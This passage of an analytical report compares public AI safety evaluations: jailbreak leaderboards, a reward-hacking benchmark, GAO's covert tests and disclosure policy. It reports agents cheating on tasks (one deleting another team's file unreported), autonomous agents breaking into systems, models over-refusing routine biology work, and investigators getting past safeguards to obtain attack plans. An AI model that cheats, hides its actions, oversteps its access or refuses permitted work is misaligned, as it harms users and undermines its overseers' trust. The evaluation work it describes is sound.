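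Counting trials is harder when attackers adapt. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's definition. One such campaign can still provide strong evidence if it would usually break an unsafe system and rarely break an acceptable one. In Kaur's illustration, the chances are 90% and 10%, so a failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. If the chances are 90% and 85%, a failed campaign cuts those odds only to two-thirds.

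Kaur recommends estimating the first of these chances by running the same campaign against a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. In a head-to-head test, the organiser could slip a weak model in among the others. If the attackers can't break that model either, their failure to break the others is little evidence that those models are safe.

### Measures of consistency

Systems M and N have the same average failure rate, but which one is more consistent depends on the measure. The figures in the table are expected values, assuming that the 100 goals are split equally into ten categories and that both of N's weak goals are in the same one. Real results would vary around these values.

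| Measure | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate per attempt | 1% | 1% |
| Goals with at least one failure in five repeats | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Goals with at least one failure in 100 repeats | 63% | 2% |
| Failure rate in the worst category | 1% | 10% |
| Failure rate on the worst goal | 1% | 50% |

N looks better when each goal is tried repeatedly because it never helps with most goals, but it helps with the other two on half of all tries. N may be the more dangerous system if those two goals concern weapons, but if they concern petty fraud, most people would probably prefer N, and its developer knows what to fix.

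Failure in any of *K* repeats is the most useful of these measures for a threat model with a persistent attacker, but readers can easily mistake it for the ordinary failure rate. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which counted 4 harmful cases among 328 requests (1.2%). Anthropic had sampled five answers to each request, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. The 1.2% is a rate per request, and readers cannot calculate the rate per answer.

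The organiser measures spread across rewordings by writing each goal in several ways and comparing the failure rates. Suppose there are ten wordings of one goal. One system fails 20% of the time on each, and another always fails on two wordings and never on the other eight. Both average 20%, but the standard deviation across wordings is zero for the first system and 40 percentage points for the second.

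The organiser has to test each wording several times, or chance variation will look like inconsistency. With five repeats per wording, the first system would show a standard deviation of about 18 points by chance alone. The analyst can estimate how much of the variation comes from chance and subtract it, but this works badly with only a few repeats.

Worst-category scores have a similar problem. Suppose a system fails 5% of the time in each of ten categories and faces 100 attempts in each. Its worst measured category will average about 8%, because chance will usually push at least one of the ten above its true rate. The organiser can avoid this by finding the worst category in half of the data and measuring its failure rate in the other half.

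Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2%) both did worst on screen-based tasks in the contest, so the gap between them doesn't depend on averaging across settings.

### Flaws that recur

All these measures count single failures, which can be flukes. According to CSET (2024), the organisers of the 2024 event at DEF CON required participants to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. The standard came from the model card, a document that describes how a model should behave. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who won the prize for best single submission, explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that, according to the card, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One offensive answer was consistent with that rate, so a participant had to show that the model answered more than 5% of such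 questions.

Suppose a participant asks 100 such questions. A model that refuses exactly 95% would answer five on average, and would answer ten or more only about 3% of the time. Ten answers would therefore be reasonable evidence of a flaw, but seven would not.

The rule was hard to explain to hackers. *To Err is AI* reports that 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and that the judges most often rejected reports because they showed a single example of a known kind of failure. On the first day, the organisers introduced prizes of $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for systematic flaws. By the end of that day they had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, because participants could mass-produce them. Shea-Blymyer had eight prompts that reliably got the model to give false legal information, and the judges told him he needed 12 more before he could win a top-tier prize.

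The organisers also logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts. But a log does not completely solve the problem of selection. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, someone who tests 20 groups of people separately has a 64% chance of finding at least one that falls below the promised rate by luck. The participant should choose the group first and then collect new answers to confirm the flaw.

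An organiser comparing several systems could likewise rerun every successful attack. For W, 20 reruns of each of the 60 successes would take 1,200 conversations. The organiser might count an attack as a recurring flaw only if it worked again in at least five of the 20 reruns. Every system needs the same threshold, because judging each one against its own model card would reward developers who promise very little. The number of recurring flaws would still depend on how hard people had attacked each system, so the organiser should publish that number beside the failure rate, which also counts attacks that worked only once.

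## What the rankings say about the developers

A failure rate, even one with a sound margin of error, describes one system on certain dates, but most readers want to know about the company behind it. A company can do well on one test by luck or because the test suited its models. If several organisers with different methods put the same companies on top, luck is a less likely explanation. Organisers do use different methods because, as *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out, there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models.

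### FAR.AI: what it costs to break a model

In July 2026 FAR.AI ranked the flagship models of four companies by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from common techniques, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500. The researchers tested the jailbreaks on requests for help with five kinds of attack: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests about one kind of attack. To save money, the researchers first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per kind and dropped it if it worked on fewer than four.

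| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, and a longer search that still found nothing would have raised it. All the prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating the real cost of an attack. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, the kind a patient expert would use.

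The judge was fairly strict about what it counted as a jailbreak. In a sample of 600 answers that people had also marked, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If it missed that share of every jailbreak's successes, one that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal, so a finding of "no universal jailbreak" is weaker than it sounds. The researchers argue that the judge's errors don't affect the comparison between models, but the two strongest companies' models failed so rarely that the sample contains little evidence of how many of their failures the judge missed. Even so, the judge's miss rate would have to vary greatly between models to explain why it found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for some and none for others.

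The test conditions differed slightly between models, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes them as identical. FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the other three. It also screened Claude and GPT with medium reasoning and the other two with high. The researchers expect more reasoning to make a model harder to break, so this difference probably put the winners, Claude and GPT, at a disadvantage.

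### Gray Swan: cheating and other hazards

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, the same day that Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index. The tracker has 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, but Gray Swan has not run every model on every benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results, GPT-6.2 Sol has nine and Gemini 4 Neon has eight, so averaging each company's results would compare the companies on different sets of tests.

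One benchmark covers reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

Of the 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, and four open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Because the test had only 25 scenarios, the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order within the top seven means little.

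It is less certain that cheating on small tasks predicts anything worse. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that it does. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. This offers some support, but the models were all trained in one company's experiments.

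On other benchmarks, the gaps are smaller or reversed. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did very badly on that test, with a failure rate that Faisal gives as 94.3% "of 15 attempts", presumably meaning the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

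### Fudan University: six models and four kinds of test

The earliest of the three comparisons, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2…* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), was published in January by a team led by Fudan University in Shanghai. The team tested four language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast) and two image generators (Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5). The tests covered text, text combined with images, and image generation, using standard test sets, adversarial attacks, several languages and checks against regulations.

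GPT-5.2 did well throughout. The other models did well in some tests and badly in others, so their ranking depended on the test. But every model was highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks, with worst-case safety rates below 6%.

That may be consistent with FAR.AI's clean result for a later GPT model, because the two measures can differ widely even for one system. Suppose each of 72 requests gets through with some trick, but no trick works on more than one request. If the worst case counts a request as unsafe when any trick works, the system is safe on 0% of requests, even though it has no universal jailbreak.

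### Where the rankings overlap

FAR.AI and the Fudan team tested different models, and Gray Swan's cheating results above come from a third set of models. The table can therefore compare results only by developer, and only for four developers.

| Developer | Fudan-led report, January 2026 | FAR.AI, July 2026 | Gray Swan's cheating test, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not tested | Joint first (Claude Fable 5) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
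| OpenAI | Strong throughout (GPT-5.2) | Joint first (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | Mixed (Gemini 3 Pro) | Third (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 8.0–19.5% (Gemini 4); 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | Mixed (Grok 4.1 Fast) | Fourth (Grok 4.5) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

FAR.AI and Gray Swan both rank Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google and xAI. Two random rankings of four companies would have the same top two one time in six, so the match alone is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence because the rankings cover very different kinds of behaviour, resisting jailbreaks and not cheating. Money doesn't explain the pattern well, since Google has more of it than Anthropic.

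The rankings are much less consistent about the size of the gaps between models. FAR.AI's prices put GPT-5.6 Sol at least 50 times ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Gray Swan's biological test puts GPT-6.2 Astra only about twice as far from failure as Gemini 4 Neon. The newer Gemini may be better than the older one, but the tests' different units alone could account for most of the difference between the two gaps.

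Smaller rankings add a few cases where two organisers tested the same model. Grok 4.5, the easiest model to break in FAR.AI's tests, also had the lowest security score on the August leaderboard from F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company. Gemini 3 Pro, which had mixed results in the Fudan report, trailed other leading models on safety in late 2025, according to CAIS. The rankings overlap too little to compare results for Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba. FAR.AI tested none of their models, and of the five, only Alibaba had a model in the Fudan report.

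### Who pays for the rankings

FAR.AI is a non-profit. It also helps developers improve their safeguards before and after release, and leads a consortium that builds tests for the EU's AI Office. The leaderboard report's acknowledgements list no funder. FAR.AI showed the companies an unredacted version before publication so they could correct factual errors.

Faisal reports that Gray Swan, a business, pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is preparing 12 more benchmarks with NVIDIA. On 2 December it added a result for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the tracker now appears to score a system containing one of Gray Swan's own products. Fudan is a public university and sells none of the models it tested.

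Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many supposedly independent evaluators share staff, board members and donors with the AI industry, or with charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. The paper's examples include the head of an evaluation group who used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. These connections are real and are evidence of a motive to skew results, but they don't show that any result was skewed.

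Some evaluators publish how much of their funding is tied to AI developers. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the non-profit's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves.

Gray Swan's results don't obviously favour its business interests. NVIDIA is its partner and did badly on hidden instructions. Google DeepMind is a client and had the worst-scoring model in the cheating test. But OpenAI and Anthropic are clients too, so readers have good reason to want a second organiser's results before relying on a close ranking.

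### Differences within one company

Google's best and worst models in the cheating test were 54.8 percentage points apart, more than the 50.1 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, within the range of Google's Gemini 4 models, while its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. Knowing only that Google or Anthropic made a model would not have predicted its score very well.

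A developer's cheaper models do not always do worse than its more expensive ones. Anthropic's small Haiku model did far worse than its large one in *BLINDSPOT*, but Claude Haiku 5.5 came second on a recent board in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, cheated almost as rarely as Astra (1.1% compared with 0.8%).

xAI's models show how much depends on the version and the kind of harm. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than its predecessor on the other four subjects, and random search found more universal jailbreaks on it overall. The next version did well on another biology test. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* pairs 61 routine research tasks with 46 that conceal a hazard. Many of the 16 configurations in its first results refused the routine tasks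 at least as often as the dangerous ones. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% on both halves. LatchBio, a software company, adds that nearly all of its refusals came from the model itself, whereas other systems relied mostly on outside filters.

| Model | Organiser | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI | Easiest of four to break, but no universal jailbreak for biology |
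| Grok 4.5 | F5 Labs | 45.20, the lowest score on the August board |
| Grok 4.6 | LatchBio, as xAI reports it | Best at refusing disguised biological hazards |
| Grok 4.7 High | F5 Labs | 93.31, third place |
| Grok 4.7 | Gray Swan | Cheated in 50.9% of runs, second worst of 20 |

Different rows of this table could be used to describe xAI as careless or as careful. All five results fit the reading that xAI may have worked hard on refusals, starting with biology, and less on how its agents carry out ordinary tasks. This is only a guess from five results by four organisers, one of which xAI chose to publicise.

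Some of the changes in score may come from how F5 Labs measured them. In July, F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25, but its August article gives the same release 70.28. Grok 4.5 scored 45.20, so xAI's safeguards appear to have improved if the July figure is used and worsened if the August figure is used. GPT-5.5 also gained 13 points between the June and July editions of the board. Either the companies changed their systems, or F5 Labs changed its test or settings.

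Companies sometimes change their safeguards without releasing a new model. The biosecurity group SecureBio now regularly runs the same 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most scores were steady between 6 October and 5 November, but that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57% within days. Tests in October and November would have given that model quite different over-refusal scores.

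### When a claim about the company is justified

Suppose company P sells four models with failure rates of 1%, 2%, 2% and 3%, and company Q sells four with rates of 2%, 4%, 10% and 12%. The averages are 2% and 7%. If the claim covers only the models the two companies sell today, the organiser has tested all of them, and with enough conversations it can confidently report a gap of five percentage points.

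A claim that P makes safer models than Q is broader, because it includes models that neither company has released yet. Each company's four models are then a sample of four, however many conversations the organiser holds with each. The standard deviations across models are 0.82 points for P and 4.76 for Q, so the standard error of the gap is

√(0.82²/4 + 4.76²/4) = 2.4 percentage points.

With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −2.4 to 12.4 points. Q's next model could easily be as safe as P's. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because models from one company share training data and methods and so are not independent samples.

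To compare developers, an organiser needs to test several models from each company, including both cheap models and flagships, from at least two generations. The test should also cover more than one kind of harm. A conclusion about the developers is much more reliable if a second organiser finds the same order by another method. Finding that every model from company P did better than every model from company Q is stronger evidence than a gap between their averages, which one very bad model can produce.

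FAR.AI's results come closest to this. FAR.AI also tested the previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It found universal jailbreaks for all three Google and xAI models but none for the four Anthropic and OpenAI models. These results justify saying that in mid-2026 Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagships resisted common jailbreaks for weapons and hacking much better than Google's and xAI's did. However, the evidence for Google comes from a single model, and the claim doesn't extend to any developer's cheaper models. The results also don't justify ranking Anthropic and OpenAI against each other, since FAR.AI found them level and Gray Swan's scores for Fable 5.2 and Astra differ by only a few points on 25 scenarios.

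### What the AI Safety Index adds

Even a broad test of products doesn't show who at the company can stop a release or what happens to an employee who raises an alarm. The AI Safety Index tries to grade companies on these things. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the domains they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

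The reviewers could consider company conduct that testing a chatbot would not reveal. They criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development if certain dangers appeared. They wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group. They found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

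The index has biases. The reviewers knew which company they were grading, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether one harsh or generous reviewer changed a result. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, but a company could reject that call and still run a careful laboratory.

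The index also overlaps with the behaviour tests, because four of the nine indicators in its Current Harms domain are public test sets, including HELM Safety and CAIS's benchmarks. When the index agrees with a ranking of models, that is partly because the index already includes results from tests of this kind.

### Whether the index rewards disclosure

A common objection to grading companies from documents is that a company can raise its grade by publishing more without becoming safer. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot always tell poor transparency from poor practice. One of its indicators is whether the company answered its survey.

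As a rough check, the third column below shows each company's average without the Information Sharing grade, calculated from the published figures. Rounding could shift these averages by a few hundredths.

| Company | Published score | Without Information Sharing | Current Harms grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.53 | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.20 | C | Yes |
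| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.87 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.32 | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.86 | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.84 | C− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.58 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.42 | D− | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.26 | F | No |

Removing the domain does not change any company's rank. That is not enough to dismiss the objection, because reviewers also needed documents to grade safety frameworks, risk assessment and governance. The last column seems more damaging to the index, because the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the grades, this would happen by chance once in 126 times. Answering may have raised the grades, or more careful companies may be more likely to answer surveys.

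The Current Harms grade depends more than any other on how the products behave. On that grade alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind remain at the top, and xAI and Mistral are at the bottom. Meta falls from fourth place to joint sixth, behind Alibaba, which did not answer the survey. Disclosure and written policies may therefore explain much of the order in the middle, but probably not who is at the top. xAI answered the survey in earlier editions and fell from fourth to seventh in the first edition it did not answer. Not answering may have lowered its grade, but FAR.AI's July results for Grok 4.5 suggest that this was not the only reason.

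### Evidence of conduct from repeated tests

An organiser who tests the same companies' models more than once can observe some of the companies' conduct without relying on what they choose to publish. Four kinds of evidence are fairly easy to collect.

The first is how quickly a company repairs a flaw. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such repair. SecureBio got access on 26 October and told OpenAI on 30 October that an early version, with its outside filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI supplied new versions on 6 November, and the updated model refused every such request. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A week is fast, although no customer was exposed in the meantime, because every version with its full safeguards had refused these requests.

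A slow repair is not always the company's fault. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose researchers have had this problem themselves. The organiser should measure repair time from when somebody at the company confirms receipt of the report, and separately record how long that confirmation took.

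It is harder to establish whether a repair lasts. OpenAI's new version might have learned to refuse little beyond SecureBio's prompts. A second test, some weeks later, needs reworded prompts. It also needs harmless requests on the same subject, in case the company has simply blocked the topic. FAR.AI plans to test each major release, which should show whether Grok's improvement in biology lasts.

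Candour here means how soon a company tells the public about a failure after learning of it, and OpenAI was quick in one case but apparently slow in another. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous attacker had broken into its systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had done it, and Faisal dates the confirmation to 21 July. But Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known for many months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki before it made this public. Judging candour from either incident alone would have been a mistake, and counting admitted incidents would be worse, because it would penalise the companies that admit them.

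The fourth is a company's willingness to be tested again, especially after a bad result. This is informative only when the test needs the company's help, because an organiser with a paid account can test a model without the company's agreement. The organiser can record which companies it invited, which accepted and what conditions they set.

The fraud test could collect all this with little extra work. Suppose the organiser finds 12 recurring flaws in chatbot A and 20 in chatbot B, and reports them to both companies on the same day. Thirty days later, the original attacks fail on 9 of A's flaws and 18 of B's. After 90 days, the organiser tries new wordings, and 8 of A's repairs still hold but only 6 of B's. B's developer repaired a larger share of its flaws within 30 days (90% against 75%), but A's developer repaired a larger share in a way that lasted (67% against 30%).

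## What the organisers should publish

The organiser of the fraud test now has failure rates for chatbots A and B and a record of how their developers repaired the flaws. Before publishing, the organiser must decide whether to say which company made which chatbot. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) chose an unusual compromise for the covert tests it released in November 2026.

### Four brands and four letters

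GAO tested the four AI platforms that people used most in spring 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It prepared two scenarios, both about planning a serious attack, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. It also gave each platform a random letter from A to D and reported the results under those letters. Readers can't tell which letter Claude has or which scenario it faced.

Investigators tested each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure. The investigators posed as ordinary subscribers who knew little about AI. They began with ready-made prompts from NIST, the research non-profit MITRE and academic studies. When these failed on all four platforms, they improvised follow-ups based on each platform's answers. They planned to stop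 once a platform had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any, and every platform produced some in less than 12.

Investigators also consulted specialists and visited some of the places in the plans. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that they found a few errors about the locations. GAO still judged the information good enough for someone to plan and carry out an attack.

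### Why nobody can rank the four platforms

Even if GAO revealed which letter stood for which platform, readers could not rank the platforms. The main results were the same for all four. Each platform gave usable information, and its safeguards reacted, but the investigators got past them. Some plans were more specific than others, but that could be due to the scenario.

The random assignment stopped staff from giving the harder scenario to a company they disliked, but it could not make the comparison fair, because each platform faced only one scenario and one may have been harder. Two platforms shared each scenario, but the investigators improvised different follow-ups for each platform. The subscriptions may also have differed. Brinsa reports that the investigators started with free accounts and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher limits, but mentions no paid plan for ChatGPT.

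The design could show that each product had a serious weakness, since one success proves that. It also supports a rough estimate for the four as a group, if a campaign like GAO's had the same chance of success on every platform. If that chance were 47%, all four campaigns would succeed only about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the true chance was probably higher. By the same standard, one success in one campaign rules out only chances below 5% for a single platform. The group estimate also assumes that the four campaigns were independent, which is doubtful if the same investigators used what they learned from one in the next.

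GAO adds that the information was not new, but that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. None of the four tests measured how long the same work would take without AI, so they are weak evidence of how much time an attacker would save.

A ranking would have needed many more campaigns. If five investigators had each tried both scenarios on all four platforms, they would have run 40 campaigns, which would have taken up to 480 hours at the pace of the original tests. Even if all 40 had succeeded, the organiser could have compared how long they took on each platform.

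### What the companies said

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that the investigators had used earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. Nobody has published a rerun of the tests, so readers cannot tell how much the improvements helped.

Anthropic's six-page reply was the longest. According to Mascaro, the company accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. FedScoop reports that Anthropic also disputed the comparison between the models. Any comparison would be weak, though GAO did not publish a ranking.

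An organiser should publish both the failure rate per response and the failure rate per campaign, or each side will quote the one it prefers. OpenAI replied to GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy, as Brinsa reports. That is a failure rate of 0.9% per response, yet GAO succeeded in its only campaign against ChatGPT. Both figures can be right, because an attacker may need only a few bad answers. FedScoop describes a similar exchange with a company it does not name, which told GAO that about two-thirds of the answers to more than 300 prompts were refusals or redirections. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, responded that the investigators had still got what they were after.

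The tests also showed why an organiser should save every conversation as it happens. Brinsa reports that two companies deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing. GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions.

### Naming or anonymity

GAO withheld information about the models to prevent misuse, according to ABC News. If it had named the products instead of labelling them with letters, an attacker could see which product had helped with which kind of plan. But the letters provide only modest protection here, because all four products failed and an attacker could try each one. The letters would protect people more if one product were much weaker than the others and its developer had not yet fixed it.

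Anonymising the models makes the results much less useful to buyers. A school choosing between Claude and Gemini cannot use a result for "Platform C". Regulators lose less, since the organiser can give them the names privately.

Naming the brands but hiding their individual results can also be unfair. Suppose three platforms had failed and the fourth had held out for the full 24 hours. Readers would know only that each brand had a 75% chance of having failed, so the most careful developer would share the blame and get no credit. GAO's tests avoided this problem because all four platforms failed.

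The best argument for anonymity is that some companies won't take part without it. The DEF CON organisers had to hide the companies' names to get their models. An organiser who uses ordinary accounts, as GAO did, does not have to offer anonymity.

Companies also worry, with some reason, about misleading publicity. The full headline of CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* includes the words "when asked to", although all four platforms had resisted at first. ABC News began its story as if the leading platforms in general had planned mass-casualty attacks, and explained only later that two of the four had received that scenario. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, said that a terrorist could get a concrete plan in less than 12 hours, but GAO had cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

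Replacing the systems' names with letters did not prevent any of this. A short statement at the top of the report would probably have helped more, for example one explaining that every platform refused at first, that each had only one test, and that the results cannot support a ranking. On balance, organisers should name the systems unless a company has yet to fix a dangerous flaw, and even then they should set a date for naming them.

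### Delayed naming and the right of reply

With delayed naming, the organiser first publishes the results with letters in place of names, then adds the names on a fixed date, perhaps 90 days after reporting the flaws to the developers. This gives the companies time to fix the flaws without letting them delay being named indefinitely.

The organiser can publish a digital fingerprint of the list that matches letters to names, and later use it to prove that it has not swapped any names. But four systems can be matched to four letters in only 24 ways, so anyone could calculate all 24 fingerprints and see which one matched. To prevent this, the organiser should add a long random string to the list before making the fingerprint, and reveal the string along with the names.

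Company replies can also reveal the names early. If GAO had listed the number of responses for each letter, the figure of 325 in OpenAI's reply might have identified ChatGPT. The organiser should check signed replies against the lettered results, or hold the replies back until it publishes the names.

Another problem with a long delay is that the products keep changing. About seven months passed between GAO's tests and the release of the results, and by then every company could say that its product was different. An organiser that waits to name the systems should retest them before naming them, and publish the old and new results together.

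GAO handled the right of reply well. It printed each company's letter in an appendix and included its evaluation of the comments. It shared its findings with companies that asked, but Anthropic said it still could not verify them. A developer needs complete transcripts of its own system's test conversations, with dates and account details, so that it can find them in its logs and check the marks.

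The organisers should give all developers the same deadline and maximum length for their replies. They should publish the replies unedited and may answer them. They should change a score only to correct an error, and list every change. Otherwise, a company with more staff to argue over individual marks could get a better score.

### What testers of security software learned

Makers and testers of anti-virus software have argued about the same questions for years. They set up the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008, and in 2018 it adopted a protocol for public tests. A tester that follows the protocol publishes a plan in advance, notifies the companies whose products it will test, and discloses how it pays for the work. The companies can comment on the plan and dispute results. AMTSO then reports whether the tester followed the protocol, but it does not vouch for the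 scores.

Some testers objected to rules that the companies under test had helped to write. NSS Labs, a testing company, sued AMTSO and three software makers in 2018, accusing them of conspiring to boycott testers who did not follow the protocol. It dropped the case the next year.

Most of the protocol would suit AI safety tests, except for the advance notice. An anti-virus company that knows a test is coming can make sure the tester has the right version and settings. An AI company could use the same warning to tighten its filters. The organiser should therefore let developers comment on the method but keep the requests and dates from them.

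MITRE, the source of some of GAO's first prompts, also tests security products. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, it imitates the methods of known hacking groups to test named products. MITRE publishes what each product detected at each step of the attack, but no overall scores, ranking or winner. It therefore doesn't have to decide how much each step matters, and buyers can look up the steps that concern them.

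MITRE did not rank the companies, so they published rankings of their own. After each round, several typically advertised a leading or perfect result, each using whichever count suited it. MITRE might have done better to publish a cautious ranking, with ties, and explain which comparisons the data could support.

Companies can also stop taking part. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out of the 2025 round, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products. They may also have been discouraged by the naming of every product, or by the cost and staff time. An organiser should list the companies that declined.

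### How much to release about the attacks

Publishing every successful attack lets outsiders check a result most thoroughly, but it also gives the attacks to anyone who wants to use them. Dziemian and colleagues divided the material from the contest they reported in March 2026.

| Material | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| The test kit, without the attacks | Everyone |
| 95 successful attacks on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model | Everyone |
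| Attacks on a partner company's own models and on open-weight models | That company |
| The full data | The UK AI Security Institute and the US CAISI |

They also offer to run their full set of 2,679 attacks on other models on request, so a developer or researcher can get a score without seeing the attacks.

The kit lets outsiders examine how the contest judged success. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions, and a model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 for how well it hid the attack. The answer had to score above 7 on every criterion. The researchers based this threshold on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Someone with their own attacks could try a threshold of 6 or 8 and see whether the models' ranking changed.

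The 95 public attacks are safer to publish because none of them worked on any closed model, but this also makes them much less useful for checking the ranking. Anyone who reran them on the closed models should get a success rate of about 0% for each model, and so could not rank Claude Opus 4.5 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A partner company can check the attacks on its own models but not on its rivals' closed ones. Only the two government institutes can check the whole ranking, and staff from both co-wrote the paper. A check by someone who had no part in the contest would be more convincing.

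Sharing attacks privately could also give partners an advantage over other developers in later contests. The researchers hope to publish updates every quarter, and a partner could train its next model on the attacks it receives.

Publishing attacks on open-weight models is risky because nobody can repair copies that people have already downloaded, whereas a company that hosts its model can repair it before the attacks come out. The contest's attacks target other people's agents, so the possible victims are businesses that run Qwen, and they can't protect themselves by keeping the attacker away from the model. Publishing attacks for the fraud goals would add little risk, since a fraudster can remove a downloaded model's refusals anyway. The risk from 95 attacks is probably small, but public parameters are not enough reason to publish attacks on a model.

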